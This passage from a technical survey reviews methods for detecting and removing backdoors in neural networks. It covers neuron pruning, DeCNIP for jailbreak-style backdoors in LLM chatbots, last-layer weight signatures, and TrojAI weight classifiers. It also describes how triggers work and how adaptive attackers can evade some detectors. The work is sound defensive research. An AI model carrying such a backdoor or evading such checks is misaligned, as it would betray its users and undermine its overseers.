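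Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a fixed trigger and one had a trigger that varied from picture to picture. For the same ε, the backdoored models always made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these pictures as the target class, while the clean model's errors tended towards a different class.

To find the responsible neurons, Adversarial Neuron Pruning learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. It optimizes the masks to keep the model accurate on clean pictures both with and without the harmful changes to its weights. Neurons with a mask value below 0.2 are suspects, and setting their weights to zero tests whether they are responsible. With 500 clean pictures, this reduced the ASR from above 92% to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 points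 on average.

The number of suspect neurons varied widely. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer cut the ASR to 0.4%. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, a faint pattern mixed into the whole picture, it took 233 neurons, or 4.8% of the total. A search with smaller weight changes removed 159 neurons and left the ASR at 65%. Another search, with the larger changes but more gradient steps, removed 296 neurons and still left the ASR at 31%, because so many neurons had become sensitive that the method could no longer pick out the right ones. These counts only roughly measure how far a backdoor has spread, since some sensitive neurons probably have nothing to do with it.

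Other researchers have had less success with the method. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both compare it with their own defences on CIFAR-10. Every backdoor started with an ASR above 90%, and the table gives the ASR that remained.

| Trigger | Wu and Wang | Xu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | 0.5% | 2.1% | 86.2% |
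| Blended pattern | 0.5% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Different for each picture | 0.9% | 0.4% | 98.2% |

The three groups used different training and pruning settings, and Xiao and colleagues used a slightly different network. Even so, a method that finds the right neurons in one laboratory but misses them in another is hard to rely on when the defender has no trigger to check the result with.

A later method, in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), also starts by raising the model's error on clean pictures. It then trains the model to recover on the same pictures, and uses both steps to expose the backdoor neurons.

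### BAN: a test for the whole model

BAN, by Xu and colleagues, uses the same kind of weight change to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The resulting errors should be spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrated in the target class in a backdoored one. The result varied a lot between repeated runs, so BAN adds a second step that separates ordinary features from possible backdoor features.

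Let g be the list of activations just before the final layer. BAN looks for a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

error using m·g − error using (1 − m)·g + λ|m|

The first term favours keeping features that are enough to classify clean pictures correctly. The second favours leaving out features that give wrong answers on their own, and the third keeps the mask small. BAN then applies the harmful weight changes and classifies the clean pictures using only the left-out features, (1 − m)·g. In a test on two small four-layer networks, the clean network assigned 419 of 5,000 pictures to the suspected class, and the backdoored network assigned 3,607.

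On CIFAR-10, with three architectures and five attacks, BAN found 290 of 300 backdoored models and flagged none of 60 clean ones, an accuracy of 97.2%. The closest competitor was BTI-DBF, a trigger-inversion method that also separates two kinds of features. Its original version found only five of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 with a blended trigger. Xu and colleagues traced this to a missing penalty on the mask and added one. The repaired version found 260 of the backdoored models and flagged nine clean ones, an accuracy of 86.4%. BAN's average advantage is given as 9.99% in the abstract, but it is 10.8 percentage points in these results.

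BAN is also faster, since it does not search class by class. On CIFAR-10, a scan took 56 seconds with BAN and 77 seconds with BTI-DBF, so BAN was 1.37 times as fast. On ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of a large photo collection, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97 minutes, so BAN was 5.11 times as fast.

The mask is sensitive to the choice of λ. In one example, its entries added up to 7,898 out of a possible 8,192 with λ = 0.7, 597 with λ = 0.8 and 22 with λ = 0.9. Xu and colleagues used 0.75 and point out that a defender can choose λ from the mask size alone, without knowing whether there is a backdoor. BAN also classifies only the model as a whole and doesn't identify which neurons are responsible.

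### Backdoor neurons in newer image and language models

CL-Guard, a method by Xiao and colleagues, identifies the neurons that contribute most to predictions on clean pictures and treats the rest as possible backdoor neurons. It traces each prediction back through the layers to give every neuron a contribution score. It then ranks the neurons for each picture, combines the rankings within each class and then across classes, and keeps the top 60% as the critical set. Backdoor neurons rarely rank high on clean pictures, although a few may for the target class.

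CL-Guard then retrains the model so that it depends mainly on the critical neurons. The average ASR fell to 2.6% over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and to 2.1% over nine attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. Choosing the critical neurons at random gave worse results, which suggests that the ranking helps to avoid backdoor neurons. The evidence that the ranking locates backdoor neurons is still weak, because the retraining accounts for part of the drop in ASR and the suspected neurons make up 40% of the network.

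*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) narrows the suspected neurons in a language model to about 0.1% of the total. The paper covers backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Its method, DeCNIP, first uses gradients to search for a short string that has the same effect. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that include the string with its average on ordinary and harmful requests without the string.

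DeCNIP picks neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign. For Llama-2-7B, a positive activation must rise by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 2.0 to 3.2 counts, but a rise from 8.0 to 9.5 does not, because it is only 19%. In most of the matrices it examines, a change from −0.4 to 0.9 also counts, since the sign changes and the difference is more than 1.

Weakening these neurons reduced the average ASR from 65.2% to 2.9% across five models and four attacks, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The strings that DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the planted triggers. However, the corresponding ASR for the planted triggers was 2.5%, which suggests that both kinds of trigger work through many of the same neurons.

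DeCNIP is less convincing as a way to detect backdoors. The main experiments covered only backdoored models, so they do not show how often the search would find a working string in a clean model. Li and colleagues accepted a string only if it reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's ASR, which a real defender would not know.

A backdoor may also use parts of the model that have an ordinary function. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models had a backdoor from pretraining that switches the output to another language. The researchers looked at attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. By copying activations between runs, they identified the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in setting the output language.

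The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing language components instead of forming a new circuit. A scanner that looks for components used only by the trigger could miss much of the mechanism of such a backdoor, and removing the shared heads could damage the model's normal control of its output language.

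## Trojan signatures in the final layer's weights

However many neurons a backdoor in an image classifier involves, it must produce a high score for the target class, and the last layer computes that score. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) looks for backdoors in this layer alone. Its test uses only the weights and needs no base model or reference models.

### Why the target row stands out

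In the last layer, each row of the weight matrix W belongs to one class and gives that class's score when multiplied by the incoming features z. In many image classifiers, z comes straight out of a ReLU, so no feature is negative.

Each training example changes row i by

change in row i = η(yᵢ − pᵢ)z

Here η is the training step size, pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for the labeled class, so clean training adds multiples of the features of cats to the "cat" row and subtracts multiples of the features of everything else.

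Poisoned pictures of dogs, ships and trucks all have the target label, but the small sticker on them leaves most of their ordinary features in place. The target row therefore gains from pictures of every class, while each of the other rows still gains only from its own. Because the features are never negative, the extra gains raise the sum of the target row's weights.

Suppose a poisoned picture has features (2, 0, 1), the model gives the target class a probability of 0.1, and η is 0.1. The target row changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (2, 0, 1) = (0.18, 0, 0.09), so its sum rises by 0.27. The brackets for all the classes add up to zero, so the other rows' sums fall by a total of 0.27. If the features were (2, −3, 1), the same step would leave every sum unchanged, so the argument relies on the ReLU to rule out negative features.

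### Dixon's Q-test

To decide whether one row is abnormal, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

They apply it to the average weight of each row. The row sums would give the same Q, since every row has the same number of weights.

For example, a model with five classes might have row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5. The gap between the two largest sums is 1.2 and the range is 1.5, so Q is 1.2/1.5 = 0.80. The critical value for five classes is about 0.71 at 95% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the class with the sum of 2.5 as the target. At 99% confidence the critical value is 0.82, so the test would not flag the model.

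Significance is harder to reach with fewer classes. At 95% confidence, the critical value is 0.47 for ten classes but 0.97 for three. With two classes, the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1 and the test is useless.

### Results on image models

Fields and colleagues tested 676 models from TrojAI, the US programme of blind detector tests, of which 174 had backdoors. The models sort artificial traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. Some triggers were coloured polygons stuck on the sign, and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole picture. The table shows how many backdoored models the test missed at two false-alarm rates.

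| Clean models flagged | Polygon backdoors missed | Filter backdoors missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 9% | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| about 4% | 2% | 19.7% |

The researchers write in their text that the method misses 2% of filter backdoors when it flags 9% of clean models, but their table lists 16.3%, and a poster by Fields and colleagues agrees with the table. To miss fewer than 5% of filter backdoors, the method would have to flag 45% of clean models.

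These rates come from thresholds, such as 0.38 for polygons, that the researchers chose after seeing the scores of the labelled models. A defender with no reference models can still run the test with the standard critical values, but Fields and colleagues do not report error rates for those. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation between rows differs by architecture and dataset, so a large set of labelled models helps to set the threshold.

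On real German traffic signs, with 43 classes and a single architecture, the scores of 20 clean and 40 backdoored models did not overlap. To check whether the test was only detecting classes with many training pictures, the researchers planted one backdoor in a class with 210 pictures and another in a class with 2,250. The target row stood out both times.

The signature was weaker when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. In the TrojAI models, the correlation between Q and the poisoned share was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. The TrojAI attacks poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data, and the traffic-sign attacks at least 10%, so these results tell us little about attacks that poison a much smaller share.

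The test also worked on face-recognition models with the Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark triggers. It missed a backdoor that the same attack had planted in an age-estimation model. The target row's average weight had risen there too, but it started unusually low and ended up among the other rows' averages. A defender with the clean original could have seen the rise by comparing the two models. Fields and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows about the test can evade it, losing about two points of clean accuracy and one point of ASR.

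### DFBScanner: 62 measurements of the same layer

Poisoning can raise the target class's constant b instead of the sum of its row of weights. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that in a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target row's average weight was unremarkable but its constant was the largest of the ten.

Poisoning can also change the length of a row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Long training on clean data tends to make all the rows about equally long, and Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) found in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* that poisoning disturbs this. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the standard deviation of the row lengths was 0.9% of their mean in a clean model and 5.3% in one with 5% of its data poisoned. In their CIFAR-10 models, the target row was consistently shorter than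 the rest. A shorter row can still have a larger sum. For example, the row (1, 1, 1) has a sum of 3 and a length of 1.7, while (2, −2, 1) has a sum of 1 and a length of 3. The shorter target rows are harder to reconcile with the results of Yu and colleagues, who got the best single measurements on most architectures by looking for unusually long rows. Whether the target row becomes shorter or longer may depend on how long the model trains.

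DFBScanner, by Yu and colleagues, combines many such measurements. It starts with a dozen for each class, including the average weight, the variance, the length, the constant and how much the row's direction differs from those of the other rows. It then expresses each one in several ways, such as its distance from the mean of all classes, which brings the total to 62. It averages the chosen measurements into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models.

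The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. Suppose the clean average for four classes is (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). A suspect model with scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) has a similarity of 0.99, and one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.95, DFBScanner would flag only the second model and identify its third class as the target.

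The main test covered 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, across 12 architectures and ten attacks. The attacks included patches, blended patterns, warping and triggers that vary from picture to picture.

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models | Detected | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 20 | 100% | 0 of 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 600 | 90.2% | 9 of 126 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 2,580 | 98.4% | 1 of 150 |
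| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1,120 | 98.2% | 6 of 84 |

Overall, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The abstract's false positive rate of 0.95% comes from a smaller selection of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. More than half of the backdoored models in each set were traffic-sign models, which were among the easier ones to detect.

The fast version of DFBScanner, which uses a separate short list of measurements for each combination of architecture and dataset, scanned a model in about one millisecond on an ordinary processor, not counting loading time. Using all 62 measurements took 728 milliseconds on average, still far faster than trigger inversion. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the fast version took about five milliseconds, so even a small device could keep rescanning a model while it is in use. Rescanning matters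 because some attackers plant a backdoor in a running model by flipping individual bits of its weights in memory. DFBScanner caught all 40 models with such backdoors and flagged none of the 20 clean ones.

DFBScanner needs far more preparation than the Q-test. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the measurements and thresholds. The backdoors in that set came from the same attacks as those in the main test, which could have inflated the results. The effect seems small, because when they prepared the scanner with a random half of the attacks, detection fell by at most two points on any dataset.

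They also tried setting the threshold without labelled models. A defender who downloads a batch of models can compare them and flag those least like the rest. In batches with 11 to 25 clean models and three backdoored ones for each architecture and dataset, this method found 51 of 54 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. It requires a batch of mostly clean models that share an architecture and a task, so a buyer with a single model cannot use it.

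An attacker who knows how DFBScanner works can cut its detection rate to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on traffic signs, though the backdoor then works less often and accuracy on clean inputs falls by two to three percentage points.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation by Fields and colleagues assumes a trigger that sends every class to one target. If the trigger affects only trucks, the target row gains only the features of trucks, and the sum of its weights should rise much less. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes the TrojAI models that Fields and colleagues used. It lists 1,104 models, half of them poisoned, with triggers that affect one class, two classes or all classes. Fields and colleagues studied 174 of the 552 poisoned models, presumably those whose triggers work on every class. How well the signature shows up in the others is an open question. Yu and colleagues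 do not test triggers with only one or two source classes either.

In the opposite case, the trigger moves every class to the next one along. No row should then stand out, so there is no outlier for the Q-test to detect. DFBScanner still flagged all 120 models with this kind of backdoor, because it compares the whole list of scores with a clean one and every row had changed.

The Q-test's need for non-negative features may explain its most striking failure. Yu and colleagues applied the average-weight test to models with patch triggers, using the best threshold they could find for each architecture and dataset. On ResNet-18, it detected 31 of 32 backdoors on CIFAR-10 and all 40 on traffic signs. On pre-activation ResNet-18, a close relative that applies its ReLUs at a different point, it detected none on either dataset. One common version of that network, DagsHub's *preact_resnet.py*, has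 no ReLU between the last convolution and the final layer, so features can be negative and a backdoor need not raise the row sum. Other versions add a ReLU there, and Yu and colleagues do not specify which they used. DFBScanner, which does not depend on the sum alone, detected 31 of the 32 backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 37 of the 40 on traffic signs.

Across the smaller selection of models, the average-weight test detected 64% of the backdoors and flagged 11% of the clean models. It did worst on handwritten digits, where it detected 3 of 20 backdoored models and flagged 10 of 22 clean ones.

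DFBScanner also works less well when there are few classes. Its best single measurement identified the correct target class in 94% of backdoored traffic-sign models and 89% of TinyImageNet models, but only 67% of CIFAR-10 models. Architecture matters as well. On CIFAR-10, the full scanner detected only 66% of backdoors in a small network that ends in two fully connected layers, and Yu and colleagues think the backdoor's changes to the weights were spread over both layers.

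### Language models of code

*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) looked for the signature in language models that classify computer programs. The models were fine-tuned from nine pretrained ones, including CodeBERT and several sizes of CodeT5, to detect either vulnerable code or pairs of code snippets that do the same thing. One trigger was a line of code with no effect, such as a check that always succeeds, and another was a renamed variable. In the vulnerability task, the trigger made the model classify vulnerable code as safe.

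Both tasks have two classes, so the Q-test could not have helped. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of the last layer's weights for each class and checked whether the target class's curve lay to the right of the other, as it had in the image models. They did not find this shift in any of the models, although most of the backdoors worked well. The ASR was at least 97% for every model that compared pieces of code.

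They then tried to force the backdoor into the last layer by freezing the pretrained weights and training only the classifier on top. With the renamed variable as the trigger, four such models had attack success rates between 61% and 74%, but the classifier's weights still showed no clear shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that the backdoor may be spread thinly over many weights because the code models are so large, or that the triggers for code models may be subtler than an image filter and require smaller weight changes. The first explanation does not fit the frozen models, in which training could change only the classifier. A simpler possible explanation is that transformers usually pass both positive and negative features to the last layer, so there is little reason to expect a larger row sum. The researchers judged the curves by eye, so their result rules out an obvious shift to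 the right but not the kind of subtler trace that DFBScanner measures.

Chatbots differ even more from the original setting, because the rows of their last layer correspond to tokens instead of classes, and a backdoor's payload need not favour any one token. For classifiers, the usual alternative to a hand-designed signature is to train a detector on the weights of many models labelled as clean or backdoored, as *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does.

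## TrojAI: blind tests of detectors trained on clean and poisoned models

To train a detector on model weights, a defender needs dozens or hundreds of models and must know which have backdoors. Few defenders could build such a collection, so the US government paid for one. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other laboratories made the models and ran the tests. Reese and colleagues report a total of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

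### How the blind tests worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task, such as classifying traffic signs, finding objects in photographs, answering questions about a passage, playing a simple game or recognising malware. In most rounds, the testers split the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. They published the training set with its labels and kept the other two on a NIST server. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. The server ran each program on the hidden test models, without internet access, and posted its score on a public leaderboard.

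TrojAI hid the test models because it wanted detectors that work unattended, and a team with access to the models could have handled hard cases by hand. Access might also have let people find backdoors just by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. The holdout set guarded against teams gradually tuning their detectors to the hidden test models, since they could submit about every 12 hours and learn a little about the test set from each score.

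The training sets shrank over time because the testers wanted detectors that could work with few examples. An image round in August 2020 came with 1,104 labelled models, and a language-model round in October 2024 came with 11.

If the backdoored models in a round were worse at the task than the clean ones, a detector could score well by spotting bad training rather than backdoors. The testers therefore set minimum standards for accuracy on clean inputs and for how reliably the backdoor worked. Another 28,235 models either fell short of these standards or were surplus.

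TrojAI's main measure was at first cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for each model, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that puts a clean model's chance of having a backdoor at 99.9% gets a penalty of 6.9, and one that puts it at 90% gets 2.3, although both make the same mistake. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities. In round 12, one team got the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. Another of its detectors separated clean from poisoned models better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

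### Linear weight classification

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues found that the average size of a model's weight matrices was no better than chance at telling clean models from backdoored ones among the image classifiers in round 11. One might expect backdoored models to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. When a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was given the size of each matrix separately, it classified 64% of them correctly, so the weights did contain a signal, but it was spread over many numbers.

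Their method looks for such a pattern in the individual weights. It treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight and looks for a flat boundary that separates clean models from backdoored ones. It needs a separate classifier for each architecture. It also leaves out any tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) whose size differs between models, as the last layer's does when the number of classes varies.

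The method first subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect's to get the weight difference, ΔW. In most rounds, the testers had fine-tuned all the models of one architecture from the same public model, which serves as the reference. The method then divides each tensor's differences by their standard deviation. For example, if a tensor's four weights are (0.50, −0.20, 0.10, 0.40) in the reference model and (0.53, −0.21, 0.10, 0.36) in the suspect, the differences are (0.03, −0.01, 0, −0.04). Their standard deviation is 0.025, so the normalised values are (1.2, −0.4, 0, −1.6). Normalising keeps the pattern of the change but removes its size, so these values would be the same if fine-tuning had moved every weight twice as far in the same direction.

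Subtracting the reference model helps because of the division that follows. Without the subtraction, the method would divide by the spread of the full weights, which fine-tuning barely alters. Subtraction alone would not make the models easier to separate with a flat boundary, since it moves every point by the same amount. Leaving out the reference model lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

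The next step reduces the number of weights, which can run to hundreds of millions. The method fits a small classifier to each tensor on part of the training set, tests it on the rest, and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers perform best. This prevents the largest tensors from dominating the selection, since a normalisation layer with 64 weights could be more informative than a token-embedding matrix, which can have 20 million.

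Within those tensors, the method scores every single weight k by how well it separates the training models on its own:

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

Suppose a weight has normalised values of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 in three clean models and 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 in three backdoored ones. The backdoored model has the higher value in eight of the nine clean–backdoored pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 and σ is 0.39. A weight that is always lower in backdoored models has an AUC of 0 and a σ of 0.5, so it is as useful as one that is always higher. The method keeps the 1,000 weights with the largest σ.

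Finally, it fits a logistic regression to the list t of 1,000 normalised values:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·t + b))

Training sets the coefficients c and the constant b. If there were only two selected weights, 1.2 and −1.6, with coefficients 0.9 and −0.5 and b = −0.2, the sum would be 1.08 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.68 and the probability 84%. With 1,000 coefficients and often fewer than 300 training models, the regression could easily overfit, so it includes a penalty on large coefficients. Huster and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the training models. Scanning a suspect model then takes a single pass over its weights, without running it.

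### Hidden units in a different order

The method compares the same position in every model, which makes sense only if that position plays a similar role in each. It usually does not in models trained from scratch, because a network's hidden units (the neurons between input and output) have no fixed order.

Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their weights, changes the order of the weights in the file but not the output for any input. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output might have hidden weights (2, −1) and (1, 1), and output weights 3 and 1. For the input (3, 1), the activations are 5 and 4, and the output is 3 × 5 + 1 × 4 = 19. After the swap, the activations are 4 and 5, and the output is still 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, but the first weight in the file has changed from 2 to 1. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a randomised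 training run is equally likely to produce any of them.

Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights of each tensor from smallest to largest. The first layer of both toy networks becomes (−1, 1, 1, 2). Each position in the sorted list now refers to a rank, such as the thousandth-smallest weight, rather than a particular connection, so the classifier compares how the weights are distributed. Sorting discards information about which weights belong to the same neuron. A layer whose units have weights (2, 1) and (1, −1) gives the same sorted list as the toy networks but computes a different function.

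Huster and colleagues tested sorting on models from a 2022 competition. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues built 3,000 image classifiers for its detection track, half of them with backdoors (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023). Unlike most TrojAI models, these did not share a pretrained starting point. Huster and colleagues used the 250 labelled models for each of the four datasets, holding out 10% at a time for testing. The table also shows the effect of sorting on the round 11 models, which the TrojAI testers had fine-tuned from public ones.

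| Models | Starting point | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
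| Round 11, ResNet | public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting rescued the digit and traffic-sign detectors, which had been close to guessing. It hurt on the fine-tuned models, where corresponding positions already play similar roles. (On the round 11 leaderboard, though, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99.)

The explanation does not cover the game-playing models in rounds 14 and 16, which also started from random weights. The unsorted classifier had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89 there, and sorting brought no improvement. For the competition, Mazeika and colleagues made the backdoored networks by fine-tuning clean ones, with a penalty that kept them similar to clean networks. A classifier could have learned to recognise traces of that procedure instead of the backdoor.

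Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images from scratch to test whether detection carries over to a different trigger. Some had a checkerboard as the trigger and others a faint watermark. A sorted detector trained on one trigger and tested on the other had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the unsorted version. With both triggers in the training set, 20 models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. On the competition models, the method generally needed about 50.

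SRI's researchers tried to build indifference to order into the detector itself. As Reese and colleagues explain, they started by asking what a function of three numbers looks like if shuffling the numbers must not change the result. Up to squared terms, an arbitrary function has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If order must not matter, the three linear coefficients have to be equal, and so do the three coefficients of the squares and the six coefficients of the products. That leaves four:

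f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

A detector for weight matrices has to ignore the order of rows and of columns separately, which takes more complicated sums of products, but the principle is the same. On small networks that recognise malicious PDF files, one such detector that read the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that used only histograms. The raw-weight detector does not scale well, because the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights would not fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card.

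### Results by round

The table gives AUCs on the hidden models for unsorted linear weight classification and the best competing method on the leaderboard at the time. It also includes a detector from ICSI that uses summary statistics of the weights.

| Round | Task | Labelled training models | Linear classification | Weight statistics | Best competitor to linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
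| 10 | object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | image classification | 288 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12 | PDF malware | 120 | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | game playing | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | game playing | 222 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Android malware | 120 | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | malicious network traffic | 48 | – | 0.72 | – |

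Competing teams generally tailored their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same settings in every round. That makes their results in rounds 10, 11, 14 and 15 impressive, and their failure in round 13 more interesting.

Rounds 10 and 13 both used object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find in a picture. Round 10 had one dataset and two architectures. Round 13 had several datasets and three architectures, and its hidden models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. Huster and colleagues tried seven versions of their method on round 13, and none had an AUC above 0.56. A linear classifier can only recognise patterns that a suspect model shares with the models the classifier was trained on. The results on the clothing classifiers suggest that detection can still work when only the trigger is new, so the other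 differences probably mattered too.

ODSCAN, the method that reached 0.93 in round 13, is a form of trigger inversion developed at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts. It searches for a patch that activates a backdoor in the suspect model, so the model does not have to resemble earlier ones. The search is difficult because a trigger might affect any class of object and any bounding box, which leaves many possibilities to try. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours per model in round 10, where the limit was ten minutes.

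ODSCAN first picks the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It starts the search on all the boxes at once, then concentrates on those whose confidence in the target class rises most. This cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. It also allows only polygon-shaped patches, which suited TrojAI because the testers often used coloured polygons as triggers.

The detector based on weight statistics did better than linear classification in round 13, though not well. For each layer, it computes statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of the weights, several measures of a matrix's size and rank, and optionally the singular values. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from these statistics. Most of them do not depend on the order of the weights, so the detector does not need to sort them. It processed every other round in under an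 hour but took 34 hours on round 13, where it computed singular values for a large number of tensors. It scored lowest, 0.72, in round 18, which had only 48 training models. An SRI detector scored 0.71 in that round.

SRI also computed gradients with respect to the weights, using inputs that carried triggers. For each layer, its researchers made a 100-bin histogram of the gradients and another histogram of the gradient matrix's eigenvalues. They trained a small network to classify models from these histograms. It reached an AUC of 0.90 in round 11 and 0.91 in round 12, compared with 0.68 and 0.67 for histograms of the weights themselves.

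In round 13 the gradient histograms gave an AUC of only 0.51. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may have failed to set off the backdoors, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent pattern. Counting which classes the models confused on the same kind of input worked better, with an AUC of 0.76. A defender inspecting an unknown model would not normally have inputs containing the trigger, so the two good results are weak evidence of what static analysis can do.

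### Overfitting, training settings and model size

In one of their own experiments, the TrojAI testers ran each detector submitted in rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used traffic-sign classifiers. One team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly on the models from rounds 2 and 4, and another team's did well in round 4 but poorly on the earlier models. Some teams' detectors carried over better with each successive round. For example, one team's round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models.

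Detectors also overfitted within a round. In round 4, one team made three consecutive submissions that did very well on the published training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to meet the round's target. Results on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

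In 10 of the first 11 rounds, combining the best detectors from several teams gave a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. But Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors helped less reliably on holdout models.

The testers then looked at which models the better detectors got wrong. Architecture and dataset often made little difference. Training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of passes through the data and the batch size mattered more. In one round on Windows malware, the five best detectors classified 61% of models correctly when the learning rate was below 0.001 and 50% when it was higher. They also did worse on models with few classes. These correlations suggest that unfamiliar training settings can make a detector less accurate even when the architecture is familiar. But they come from the models the testers happened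 to build, so they do not show that changing a setting would hide a backdoor.

Model size was the more serious problem for weight analysis. With the dataset and trigger type fixed, the weight-statistics detector became less accurate as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. If a task takes up nearly all of a network's capacity, a backdoor has to disturb weights that the task needs, which should leave visible traces. A network much larger than its task requires has many weights that hardly matter, and a backdoor can consist of small changes spread over them.

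Huster and colleagues found some support for this in round 9, which had three language tasks with three architectures each. Their question-answering detectors worked better for the simpler models, Electra and DistilBERT, than for RoBERTa. The amount of labelled data also mattered. Many of the classifiers did poorly with the 210 training models provided, about 23 for each combination of task and architecture. With the released test models added to the training set, every AUC was at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77.

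Spare capacity is a plausible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect. Larger models also give the detector more features to learn from, which makes overfitting more likely unless the number of training models grows too. Backdoors may also be easier to detect in some architectures than in others. The testers' results are mixed as well. In the Android malware round, detectors correctly classified 95% of the models with at least five layers but only 87% of the shallower ones.

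If the explanation is right, one defence would be to train models no larger than their task requires, as Huster and colleagues suggest. That might suit a malware classifier, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a general-purpose language model.

### Natural trojans and weak backdoors

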